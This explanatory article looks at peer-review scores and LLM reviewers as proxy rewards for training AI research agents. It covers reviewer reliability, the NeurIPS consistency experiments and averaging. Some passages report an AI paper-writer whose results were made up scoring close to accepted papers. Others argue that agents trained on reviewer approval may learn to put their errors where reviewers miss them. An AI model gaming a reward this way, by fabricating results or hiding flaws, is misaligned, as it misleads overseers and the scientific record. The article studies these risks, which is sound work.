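# Peer review and language-model reviewers as rewards for research quality: reliability, bias and exploitability

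## What does it mean to reward research by its reviews?

In peer review, other specialists judge whether a piece of research is sound and worth publishing. In machine learning, most peer review happens at large annual conferences, where reviewers give each paper a written critique and a numerical score. More recently, developers have built LLM reviewers by prompting or training large language models (LLMs) to write similar critiques, usually with scores. AI agents have also begun to do research themselves, from the literature search to the finished manuscript. One obvious way to improve these agents is to train them using the scores their papers receive as rewards. Whether that works depends on how closely the scores follow the quality of the research.

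### Training on a reward

In reinforcement learning, a developer sets an agent a task, the agent attempts it (one attempt is an episode), and some scoring rule turns the outcome into a single number, the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that whatever led to high rewards becomes more likely. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, has the model attempt the same task several times over. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, give the quantity it works with as

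A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation run over the whole group of attempts. The algorithm reinforces attempts with a positive A_i and discourages the others. So only differences within the group count. A judge who is two points too generous to every paper does no harm, because the subtraction removes the two points. A judge who is two points too generous to papers with long bibliographies will teach the agent to write long bibliographies.

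*Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research agents, covers two ways to compute a reward. Fixed rules compare the agent's answer with a reference answer, for instance by checking for an exact match. Alternatively, an LLM scores the output against criteria such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. Fixed rules suit mathematics with known answers, or code that has to pass tests. A new research paper has no reference answer, so a human or machine has to judge it.

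A score should track the ground truth, which is whether the research is correct and valuable. A proxy reward is a measurable score that the developer uses in training in place of the quality they want. Review scores are proxy rewards, as are nearly all the available alternatives.

### Long episodes and late verdicts

A model can attempt a school mathematics problem in seconds or minutes, so thousands of attempts are practical. Research tasks can take much longer, more than 12 hours each in *KLong* (2026), which trains an agent on very long tasks. *KLong* describes ordinary end-to-end reinforcement learning as infeasible at that length and instead raises the time limit in stages. A judge model scores the agent's code against a tree of criteria.

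When the only reward comes at the end, longer tasks also give a sparser and noisier signal per step. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats this problem as central to the field. A score of 4 out of 6 doesn't show which of the several hundred decisions behind a paper deserve the credit, and spreading the credit evenly rewards steps that had nothing to do with the outcome. *Tev* (2026) offers one remedy, a set of 1,170 task environments that reward partial progress. But *Tev* could build a measure of progress into each task because it generated the task from a specification, and nobody has a specification for a discovery.

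Finding out whether research is good can also take too long to provide a reward for a training run, because other people have to try the method, fail to reproduce it, build on it or drop it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. Michelson and Morley's experiment gave evidence against it in 1887, and special relativity came eighteen years later, in 1905.

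So developers look for signals that arrive sooner, and LLM review is by far the fastest. For its 2026 meeting, the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence gave one AI review to every paper in full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system reviewed all 22,977 papers in under 24 hours, for less than a dollar each.

Human review takes months and a great deal of expert time. At the 2026 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, reviewing opened on May 29, and authors saw their reviews on July 22 and their decisions on September 24, according to the timeline in the *Evaluations & Datasets* reviewing guidelines (NeurIPS, 2026). The 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations had 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, or about four each (ICLR, 2026). A lab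 that wanted human scores for thousands of agent-written papers a week would soon run out of reviewers.

Citations take longer still. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as the sum of its expected citations over all future years, though in practice they stop counting at some finite point. Citation counts are easy to collect, but they exist only for old papers. To reward new work, Tong and colleagues first trained a model on 720,341 pairs of existing papers to predict which of the two would collect more citations, then used its predictions to train a second model that proposes research ideas. *ReviewGuard* (2026) similarly trains an LLM reviewer to match later citations instead of the original reviewers' opinions. Both approaches reward predicted citations, and citations are themselves a proxy for worth.

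Replication, or repeating a study to see whether its result holds, comes closest to the ground truth on correctness, but someone has to be willing to do it and someone has to pay for it.

| Signal | Delay | Cost | What it observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM review | Under a day for 22,977 papers (Biswas and colleagues) | Under $1 a paper | The manuscript |
| Human conference review | About eight weeks to the reviews, four months to the decision (NeurIPS) | Hours of specialists' time per paper | The manuscript and the authors' replies |
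| Citations | Years | Very little to collect | How much other researchers refer to the work |
| Replication | Often years, if it happens | Redoing the study | Whether the result holds |

The signals that arrive in time for training are mostly the ones that look only at the manuscript.

### Why alignment research is a hard case

This problem is acute in AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. On a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, experts reliably agree on what counts as success. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and human judgment is systematically wrong on some of them. Those tasks are worrying because human approval no longer indicates that the work is right.

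Researchers who try to make models more capable can mostly get quick feedback by training a model, running a benchmark, adjusting and repeating. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful system will do serious harm once deployed, but they can't safely deploy it to find out. They study substitutes instead, such as tests of honesty or models deliberately trained to have some flaw, and then someone has to make an imprecise judgment about how far the results apply to the real case. Later experiments tend to catch errors of this kind in physics, but in alignment the later experiment might be the deployment of a dangerous system.

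If an agent learns from reviewers' approval under these conditions, Bowkis and colleagues expect its remaining errors to occur mostly where reviewers are least likely to notice them. They argue for this but do not measure how often it happens. They acknowledge that human alignment research also contains undetected errors. They also acknowledge that much alignment work, such as writing experiment code, looks crisp, but they reply that crisp-looking tasks involve many small judgment calls. For example, an agent that tests a model for bad behavior must choose which behaviors to look for and how to interpret what it finds.

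### One conference review cycle

Most of the evidence on review scores comes from machine-learning conferences. The steps below describe how one of them, NeurIPS, produces a review score. They follow its *Main Track Handbook* for authors and reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026) and give the dates of the 2026 cycle.

1. Authors submit an anonymous paper with up to nine pages of main text. Reviewers do not know who wrote it, and authors do not learn who reviews it.
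2. Reviewers bid for papers they would like to read, and the organizers assign each paper to a few of them, usually three or four.
3. By June 25 each reviewer has written a summary, a list of strengths and weaknesses, and questions for the authors. The reviewer rates quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4 and gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), plus a confidence from 1 to 5.
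4. The area chair, the senior committee member who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, writes a first meta-review saying which concerns matter most. This step is new as a pilot in 2026.
5. Authors see everything on July 22 and have five days to reply. They may report new results but may not revise the paper.
6. Reviewers, area chair and authors discuss the paper for a week. The reviewers and the area chair then go on for another week without the authors, and reviewers can change their scores.
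7. The area chair writes a final meta-review with a recommendation to accept or reject, and goes over it with a more senior chair. Authors hear on September 24.

Most papers fail. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers in 2026, which is 27.4% of the valid submissions.

A developer who trains on average review scores is using a different proxy from one who trains on acceptances, because acceptance does not depend on scores alone. NeurIPS instructs area chairs, "Don't focus too much on the scores", and asks them to read the comments. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), a post announcing the pilot, credits area chairs' judgment with largely determining the program. A score also does not mean that anyone has verified the paper. A reviewer who picks a confidence of 3 out of 5 is declaring that they did not carefully check the mathematics and other details, and reviewers need not read the supplementary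 material.

### Judges who agree and are wrong

People often confuse reliability with validity. Reliability is how closely repeated, independent judgments of the same paper agree, while validity is how closely a judgment tracks the quality it is supposed to measure.

Suppose two judges score papers by counting references. Both will prefer a paper with 80 references and a gap in its main proof to one with 20 references and a correct proof. They will agree on every other pair of papers too, so their scores are perfectly reliable. But the scores are valid only to the extent that papers with more references contain better research, and that link is probably weak.

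Now suppose one of them occasionally loses count. That error is noise: it differs between judges, and adding a few more counters would average it out. The belief that references make a paper good is bias, an error the judges share, and a thousand more counters would leave it exactly where it was. In symbols, judge j's score for paper i is

s_ij = q_i + b_i + e_ij

with q_i the true quality, b_i the shared error and e_ij the judge's own error. Averaging over many independent judges drives the e term toward zero and leaves q_i + b_i.

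Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues tested reliability in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) by having two committees review the same NeurIPS submissions. Even perfect agreement would not have shown that the committees were judging quality, because both could have scored papers on something else, such as the number of references. LLM reviewers need particular care here, because ten reviews from one model all reflect the same training. Their agreement is easy to get and is little evidence that they are right.

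### Choosing, revising, training

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. How quickly this happens depends on how hard they optimize for it, and people use review scores as targets for research in three quite different ways.

The mildest is choosing among finished papers, which is what a conference does. The judge's errors then matter only to the extent that the pile already contains papers that benefit from them. If two submissions out of a hundred have absurdly long bibliographies, reference-counting judges will wrongly promote two papers. (Human authors do write with reviewers in mind, so even this pile is not innocent.)

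Using reviews to guide revision adds optimization pressure, because the author works on whatever the reviewer criticized. *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma et al., 2026) tested this kind of revision on 30 ICLR submissions, 25 of them rejected and 5 borderline acceptances. An agent revised each paper's code, experiments and text through five versions, at about nine hours a run. Between versions, an LLM reviewer with no memory of earlier drafts wrote new comments. Scores rose much more than when the agent used the same fixed self-review prompt every round. The agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing experiments, but only 2 of 18 in the underlying idea.

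Much of that looks like real improvement, since the agent ran new experiments. Because the LLM reviewer both gave the advice and scored the result, Vats and colleagues also had a separate system, Stanford Reviewer, score the successive versions, and its scores rose too. This rules out a quirk peculiar to one reviewer, but the two could still share preferences that raised both sets of scores, since Stanford Reviewer is also an AI system.

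Training a model on review scores applies the strongest optimization pressure, because the judge's preferences go into the model's weights and shape every paper it writes afterwards. *CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained a paper-writing model this way, using scores from a reviewing model trained on ICLR 2024 papers and their reviews. The writing model produced three papers from each reference list, the reviewing model scored them, and training pushed the writing model toward the best of the three and away from the worst. The cycle then repeated with papers from the updated writing model.

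To save time, Weng and colleagues had the writing model make up its experimental results. They state this openly and intended other models to run the experiments. The papers averaged 5.36 on a ten-point scale in simulated review, compared with 5.24 for human preprints and 5.69 for accepted papers. This score, the proxy reward for research quality, did not depend on whether the experiments had been run.

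So a judge's record in one of these jobs is weak evidence about another. Weng and colleagues' reviewing model predicted the scores of human-written papers with 26.89% less error than individual human reviewers, which is good evidence that it can help choose among finished papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, concludes that fixed tests like this can overstate how reliable AI reviewers are once authors can observe them, query them and adapt. This concern applies to training, where an agent spends most of its time doing these three things.

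## Would a second committee accept the same papers?

An agent can learn about research from review scores only if the scores depend more on the paper than on who reviewed it. NeurIPS measured this in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees.

### The 2014 experiment

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the experiment that its authors ran as program chairs of the 2014 conference. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random. They split the reviewers into two committees at random, and divided the area chairs between the committees by hand so that each half covered the whole field. Each of the 170 papers went through the full process twice, and its authors wrote a separate rebuttal for each committee. The conference accepted a paper if either committee accepted it.

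Before seeing the results, Cortes guessed that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence guessed 20%. The median guess on a public forecasting site was about 30%. Four papers dropped out, leaving 166.

| 2014 | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 21 + 22 = 43 papers, or 25.9%. Whether that is a lot depends on how often two committees would disagree if they ignored the papers altogether. Suppose each accepts a share p of the papers at random. The chance that the first accepts a given paper and the second rejects it is p(1 − p), and the chance of the reverse is the same, so

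expected disagreement = 2p(1 − p)

With p = 0.25, the round figure that Cortes and Lawrence use, this gives 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5%, or about 62 of the 166 papers. The real committees therefore disagreed about 31% less often than random ones would have. (They accepted slightly more than a quarter of the papers, 87 times in 332 decisions. At that rate of 26.2% the baseline is 38.7%.)

The baseline depends heavily on p. Random committees would disagree on 50% of papers at a conference that accepts half of them, which is the maximum, and on only 2% at a conference that accepts one in a hundred. A low disagreement rate can therefore just mean that both committees rejected nearly everything.

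One weakness of the design is that the area chairs, unlike the reviewers, knew which papers were duplicates. Lawrence's *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* does not rule out that the chairs treated those papers slightly more kindly.

### The 2021 experiment

By 2021 the conference received more than five times as many submissions, and the program chairs wanted to know whether growth had made its decisions noisier. As Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, the program chairs again chose 10% of the papers at random, and 882 of these were still under review when the first reviews came out. They assigned each paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split them at random between two copies of the paper. This time they didn't tell the reviewers or area chairs which papers had been duplicated. The authors found out just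 before they saw their reviews, and the program chairs asked them to answer each set independently.

| 2021 | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 did not accept |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 99 | 96 |
| Committee 2 did not accept | 107 | 580 |

Here the committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. They accepted 22.7% of the papers on average, and two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1%.

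The 580 papers in the bottom right corner include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Beygelzimer and colleagues count these as agreements, although neither committee ever reached a decision on them. Huang (2026) excludes them in *The Review Lottery*, which leaves 203 disagreements among 764 papers, or 26.6% (95% interval 23.6% to 29.8%). Excluding them also changes the disagreement rate expected by chance. The committees made 401 acceptances in 1,528 decisions, a rate of 26.2%, so two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.262 × 0.738 = 38.7% of them. The improvement over chance therefore falls from 35% to 31%.

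The disagreement rate depends on how the committees would have judged the 118 withdrawn papers. It is 23.0% if they would have agreed on all of them, and 26.6% if they would have disagreed as often as they did on the other papers. Authors were most likely to withdraw when both copies were heading for rejection, so many of the 118 were probably unrecorded agreements. For a comparison with 2014, though, 26.6% is the better figure, because Cortes and Lawrence also left out withdrawn papers.

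| | 2014 | 2021, all papers | 2021, without withdrawn papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 | 764 |
| Average acceptance rate | 26.2% | 22.7% | 26.2% |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% | 26.6% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 38.7% | 35.1% | 38.7% |
| Accept precision | 50.6% | 49.4% | 49.4% |

On that comparison the two experiments gave almost the same result. The small apparent improvement from 25.9% to 23.0% comes from the withdrawn papers.

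### Why a quarter and a half are the same result

The 2014 experiment became famous for a different number. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other accepted only about half. This share is the accept precision, and it follows from the disagreement rate by simple arithmetic. If each committee accepts a share a of the papers and the two disagree on a share d, then half of the disagreements are papers that the first committee alone accepted. So the committees share a − d/2 of the papers, and

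accept precision = (a − d/2) / a = 1 − d/(2a)

For 2021 this is 1 − 0.230/0.454, or about 49%. The two committees agreed on about three quarters of all papers but about half of the accepted ones, because most submissions were rejected and most of the agreement was on those.

(The figure of 50.6% appears in accounts of both experiments with opposite meanings. In 2014, 44 of 87 acceptances, or 50.6%, had the other committee's support. In 2021, 203 of 401 acceptances, also 50.6%, did not.)

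If committees accepted papers at random, their accept precision would equal their acceptance rate, about a quarter, so the real committees did roughly twice as well as chance. The estimates are fairly imprecise. Cortes and Lawrence give a range of 38% to 64% for 2014, which is wide because the experiment included so few accepted papers. Huang calculates 43% to 55% for 2021. The withdrawn papers don't affect accept precision because no committee had accepted them.

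Rejected papers were much less likely than accepted ones to get a different decision from the other committee. In 2021, one committee accepted 14.9% of the papers the other had rejected, compared with 17.5% in 2014. Excluding withdrawn papers, the 2021 figure is 18.0%.

### At the top of the list

NeurIPS selects a few of its accepted papers for a talk (an oral) or a short presentation (a spotlight). In 2021 one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for an oral or spotlight, and the other picked 25. They agreed on 3. Each committee rejected more than half of the other's spotlights (13 of 25 and 13 of 23).

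If this conference had accepted only orals and spotlights, its accept precision would have been 6 in 54, or 11%. The two committees both picked three papers, and chance would have produced about one. They probably agreed more than chance would explain, but three papers are too few to say how much more. Beygelzimer and colleagues put the improvement over the random baseline at only 3%, which matches a count of 51 disagreements that includes the 3 papers both committees picked. Counting only the 48 papers that one committee picked alone gives a disagreement rate of 5.4%, against 5.9% by chance, which is an improvement of about 8%. Both estimates are far below the 35% improvement for ordinary acceptance.

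Much of this drop would happen even if the reviewers were equally good at judging every paper. The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.586. If scores follow a bell curve with this correlation and each committee accepts its top-scoring 23%, the two will share about 51% of their picks, which is close to what happened. They will share about 38% if each accepts its top 10%, and only about 26% at the top 3%. The real committees agreed less than this on orals and spotlights. With so few papers, the gap could be due to chance, or the committees may have chosen those papers partly for reasons that the scores don't capture.

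In his account of the 2014 experiment, Lawrence explains why selective conferences look so inconsistent. Paper quality is a continuum, and the acceptance threshold often falls where many papers are close in quality. When only a few papers deserve a place, many others are just below them, and a small error can get one of those accepted.

A smaller experiment at the 2018 European Symposium on Algorithms (ESA) shows the same pattern more directly, because two committees each reviewed all 51 submissions to one of the conference's two tracks. Bast (2018), in *The ESA 2018 Track B Experiment*, matched the 12-member committees by gender, seniority, continent and topic. Each committee accepted 11 papers, and 7 were on both lists. Nine papers were "clear accepts" in one committee, meaning every reviewer gave them the highest score. The other committee rejected four of these and rated only two as clear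 accepts.

The committees agreed much more about bad papers. In *From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment*, published by Communications of the ACM, Bast writes that one committee had 20 clear rejects and the other had 17, and neither considered accepting any paper on the other's list. Bast thinks decisions at larger and less tightly organized conferences are probably more random than this.

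This inconsistency is a problem for a developer who wants a reward that finds the best work. At a correlation of 0.586, a paper that scores two standard deviations above average with one committee will, on average, score only about 1.2 above with another. The difference is due to luck in which reviewers the paper was assigned. Training responds most strongly to the attempts with the most extreme scores, so it would reinforce that luck along with the quality. Human decisions look more useful for teaching an agent to avoid clearly bad papers than to write outstanding ones.

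### Are disagreements at the borderline harmless?

Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. They received answers about 99 of the 203 disputed papers, but heard from both committees about only 18. In 48% of the answers, the chair said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way, with no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7%, the chair thought the other committee had been right.

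If most disputes are of the borderline kind, they may not matter much. A conference loses little by taking one of two nearly equal papers instead of the other. Beygelzimer and colleagues also tried ignoring near misses, such as a rejection by one committee and an acceptance that the other had marked as possible to downgrade. Disagreement then fell from 23.0% to 16%. (It would be wrong to compare this with the 35.1% baseline, since the same rule would excuse some of the disagreements between random committees too.)

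Lawrence (2024), in *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*, prefers inconsistent errors to consistent ones. Cortes and Lawrence had earlier explained that, since committees will make mistakes, variation between them can keep the same type of paper from being rejected every time. The same applies to a training reward, where noise mostly slows learning but bias changes what the model learns.

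That defense covers perhaps half of the cases. In others, the chairs reported that expert reviewers disagreed about the value of a contribution or the severity of its limitations. Sometimes one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or earlier work that was too similar. The program chairs rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what they considered a fatal flaw. With only one committee, papers like these could have been accepted, and an agent trained on the decision would have been rewarded for a flawed paper.

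The survey answers may be biased. The chairs were commenting on decisions they had helped to make, and Beygelzimer and colleagues suspect that those who replied were more diligent than average.

The NeurIPS committees reached these different decisions after the reviewers on each had discussed the papers. Discussion can still increase agreement between committees. At ESA, the first round of discussion raised the similarity of the two committees' rankings from 46% to 63% among papers with some chance of acceptance. A further round comparing the remaining papers did not increase it.

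In 2021, some authors put much more work into answering the committee that seemed likelier to accept their paper, and for 50 papers they left comments only on the copy with the higher average score. This probably made the committees look less consistent than they were, because the copy that was already ahead got the stronger response. It may also explain why committees accepted only 22.7% of the duplicated papers, compared with 25.8% of the papers outside the experiment. A smaller problem with the 16% figure is that some area chairs changed a decision without updating the box that showed whether it was a close call, so nine papers ended up as rejections marked as possible to downgrade.

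### Since 2021

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment at NeurIPS, ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) or ICLR since 2021. In October 2026, Huang still counted the 2014 and 2021 experiments as the only direct measurements. Submissions to NeurIPS grew from 9,122 in 2021 to 21,575 in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*.

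Two recent experiments at these conferences concern reviewers' use of language models, and neither has a second committee decide on the same papers. ICML's *LLM Policy* allows the program chairs to assign some reviewers at random to one of two sets of rules on using LLMs and compare their scores. In NeurIPS's *AI reviewing experiment*, reviewers get different amounts of guidance on working with an LLM, and area chairs rate the reviews without knowing how much guidance each reviewer got.

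In 2026, someone exploited a flaw in ICLR's reviewing website and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. After reports of threats and collusion, ICLR restored all scores to what they had been before the rebuttals and gave every paper a new area chair. The organizers found that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to earlier years. But this is weak evidence about whether a second committee would accept the same papers, because the new chairs worked from the old reviews and there was no second decision to compare with theirs.

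Huang used 134,912 public reviews of 36,113 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the papers and how much from the reviewers. Huang then used these estimates to simulate two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed 20% to 25% of the time, depending on the year, with no robust trend.

Huang's simulation probably somewhat underestimates how often two committees would disagree. Huang checked it against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, and with four reviewers per paper it predicted 21.9% disagreement, while the real committees had 26.6%. The simulation assumes that two area chairs who see the same scores always make the same decision. When Huang let their decisions vary, the prediction rose to 25.7%. But the check is weak evidence about how noisy reviewers are, because a version with far noisier reviewers also passed it.

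*APRES* (2026), which describes a system for revising and evaluating papers, ran a version of the two-committee test with LLM reviewers. The LLM reviewers disagreed with each other less often than the human committees had. Agreement was especially high between models from the same family, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 or two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. This may be partly because they make the same errors.

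## How much do individual reviewers agree, and how much does averaging help?

A committee's decision combines several reviews with a discussion and an area chair's judgment. A developer who wanted human scores for training would more likely pay for separate reviews and average them. The number of reviews each paper needs depends on how closely individual reviewers agree.

### Two measures of agreement

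Most studies report one of two numbers. One is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers. It is also the expected correlation between two randomly chosen reviews of the same paper. It is 1 if all reviewers of a paper give it the same score, and 0 if two reviews of the same paper are no more alike than reviews of two different papers.

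Kappa suits verdicts such as accept or reject. It measures how far agreement gets from the chance level toward perfection:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers each recommend half of the papers, they will agree on 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.17 means that they agree on 58.5%. (The 31% improvement over random committees at NeurIPS 2021 is a kappa of 0.31.)

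Reviewers can give very similar scores and still have a low intraclass correlation. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied four Norwegian research funders that score applications from 1 to 7. Reviewers at one of them, the Foundation Dam, were on average only 0.54 points from an application's mean score, the smallest gap of the four. Dam also had the lowest intraclass correlation, 0.18, because nearly all its applications got similar scores. The same may be true of the European Union's Marie Curie grants, where Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, report very high agreement and suggest that the quality of the proposals partly explains it. Training needs reviewers who can tell papers apart, so the intraclass correlation is the more relevant measure.

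### Journals and grant proposals

Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 70 reliability coefficients from 48 studies of journal reviewing, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average kappa was 0.17. The average intraclass correlation was 0.34 assuming the true value varies between studies, and 0.23 assuming it is the same in all of them. The second assumption gives large studies more weight.

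Even 0.34 is probably too high. Larger studies found less agreement, and Bornmann and colleagues think small studies mostly got published when they found high agreement. They detected no difference in agreement between scientific fields. They also detected no effect from hiding authors' names from reviewers, but only 3 of the 44 coefficients in that analysis came from journals known to do so.

The most pessimistic result comes from grant proposals. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, imitated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement in the ratings, in the written critiques, or in how reviewers turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a rating.

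Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, argue that a coefficient of zero doesn't make grant review arbitrary. The zero came from 83 ratings, with a 95% interval of 0 to 0.14, and all 25 applications had won funding at the first or second attempt. Without weak applications, there is less difference in quality for reviewers to agree about. In two datasets that included every kind of submission, they found values above 0.6. These probably describe the average of about three reviews, since *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* compares them with other multiple-reviewer figures. A value of 0.6 for three reviews corresponds to about 0.33 for one.

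Hesselberg's team had far more data (134,991 reviews before exclusions) and found intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.29 for single reviews. Leaving aside Pier's sample of successful applications, a single review of a paper or proposal seems to have a reliability of roughly 0.2 to 0.35.

### Half of a score is personal

Machine-learning conferences look better at first. Cortes and Lawrence had about 6,000 scores from NeurIPS 2014, on a ten-point scale, and split each score into three parts:

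y_ij = f_i + o_j + e_ij

Here f_i is the part of the score that all reviewers of paper i share, o_j is how generous or harsh reviewer j is in general (the offset), and e_ij is reviewer j's personal opinion of that paper. Cortes and Lawrence call f_i objective quality, but it also includes any bias that the reviewers share.

The model can separate these parts because each paper has several reviewers and most reviewers have about four papers. A reviewer who scores all four papers lower than the other reviewers do is probably harsh, while one who scores only one of them lower probably dislikes that paper.

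| Part of the score | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Paper quality (f) | 1.28 | 46% |
| Reviewer offset (o) | 0.24 | 9% |
| Personal opinion (e) | 1.27 | 46% |

Conferences can estimate how harsh or generous each reviewer is and subtract that offset, which is called calibration. This raises the expected correlation between two reviews of a paper only slightly, from 1.28/2.79 = 0.46 to 1.28/2.55 = 0.50. Calibration would help even less in Norway, where Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that it would reduce disagreement by about 1.5%.

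The other half of a calibrated score reflects the reviewer's personal opinion. If these opinions follow a bell curve, two reviewers of the same NeurIPS paper will differ by about 1.3 points on average, even after calibration. On the NeurIPS scale, one point separated a paper marginally below the acceptance threshold (5) from one marginally above it (6).

Training could make this worse for the reason Erosheva and colleagues give. Group relative policy optimization compares attempts at the same task, which probably differ less in quality than conference submissions do. If the standard deviation of their quality is half as large, the variance of f falls to 0.32, and the correlation between two reviews falls to 0.32/(0.32 + 1.27) = 0.20. The algorithm then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so small differences count as much as large ones, even when they are mostly luck.

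### What averaging should achieve

Averaging k independent reviews leaves the variance of f unchanged and divides the variance of e by k. If single reviews correlate at r, the averages of two separate sets of k reviews should correlate at

r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. For r = 0.5 and three reviewers it gives 1.5/2 = 0.75.

| Correlation of single reviews | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 10 reviewers |
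|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 (Bornmann and colleagues, lower estimate) | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.34 (Bornmann and colleagues, higher estimate) | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| 0.50 (Cortes and Lawrence) | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Researchers often treat 0.75 as the threshold for good reliability. The Norwegian funders used an average of three to five reviewers per application, which gave a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75.

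Each 2014 NeurIPS committee averaged at least three reviews per paper, so the two committees' average scores should have correlated at about 0.75. They correlated at only 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065, which is about three standard errors too low. Cortes and Lawrence consider 0.55 consistent with their model because they expected 0.502, but that is the expected correlation between two single reviews.

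Their simulation of the conference, which did average three reviews, was also too optimistic. It predicted that a second committee would accept about 63% of the first one's papers, but the actual second committee accepted about half. Cortes and Lawrence point out that the small sample could explain the difference, and that their simulation leaves out the discussions.

A correlation of 0.55 between averages of three reviews implies, by the formula, a correlation of only 0.29 between single reviews, which is much closer to the figures for journals and grants.

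### Why the committees fell short

No experiment has explained the gap at NeurIPS, so the explanations below are inferences. Discussion among reviewers is an obvious possible cause. If the reviewers on one committee move their scores toward each other, their consensus will show up in the model as paper quality. The other committee discusses the paper separately and may settle on a different score.

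For this effect to produce 0.50 within committees and 0.55 between them, about 27% of the variance that the model attributes to the paper would have to come from the committee. Adding reviewers to the same two discussions would then never raise the correlation between the committees above 0.73.

In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) studied how discussion changed agreement among 42 reviewers in four mock NIH panels. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Within panels, alpha rose from 0.09 before discussion to 0.67 in the final scores. Between panels, it fell from 0.23 to −0.05, but this result is much less certain because only 12 applications were discussed in more than one panel.

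Their recordings show how a panel can converge. On the NIH scale, 1 is the best score and 9 the worst. Three reviewers had each announced a final score of 4 for one application when the chair remarked that this was very high, given the concerns they had raised. One reviewer changed to a 5, and the other two immediately followed. The three agreed as closely as before, but their new score partly reflected the chair's idea of what a 4 means.

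There is also evidence against this explanation. At NeurIPS 2014 the correlation between the committees fell as late reviews came in and then recovered during the discussion period, although the estimates were very uncertain. Discussion also brought the two ESA committees closer together. The explanation can only account for the gap if Cortes and Lawrence fitted their model to scores from after the discussions.

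The authors' separate replies to each committee may have contributed too, since a persuasive reply could have raised all of one committee's scores without affecting the other's. Scores that reviewers submit before any discussion or reply would avoid both problems, and the Spearman–Brown formula assumes that kind of independence.

### Noise or different standards?

The personal part of a score can come from both mistakes, such as misreading a proof, and lasting differences of opinion about what makes research good. The model can't separate the two because each reviewer scores a paper only once. Asking reviewers to score the same paper again months later would help, since their mistakes would probably change more than their standards. Most research on grant review has compared different reviewers instead.

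A survey of authors at NeurIPS 2021 offers some indirect evidence. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues asked people with several submissions to rank them by scientific contribution, and reported the results in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*. Co-authors who ranked the same pair of joint papers disagreed about a third of the time. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher about a third of the time.

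Two co-authors who ranked their papers at random would disagree on half the pairs. If opinions follow a bell curve, disagreeing on a third of pairs corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, the same as the estimated correlation between two calibrated NeurIPS reviews. Co-authors know their papers far better than reviewers do, so hurried reading probably doesn't explain their disagreement. They may disagree for other reasons, such as preferring the paper they worked on most. They are also biased judges of their own papers. The median author gave a paper a 70% chance of acceptance, even after being told that the recent rate was about 21%.

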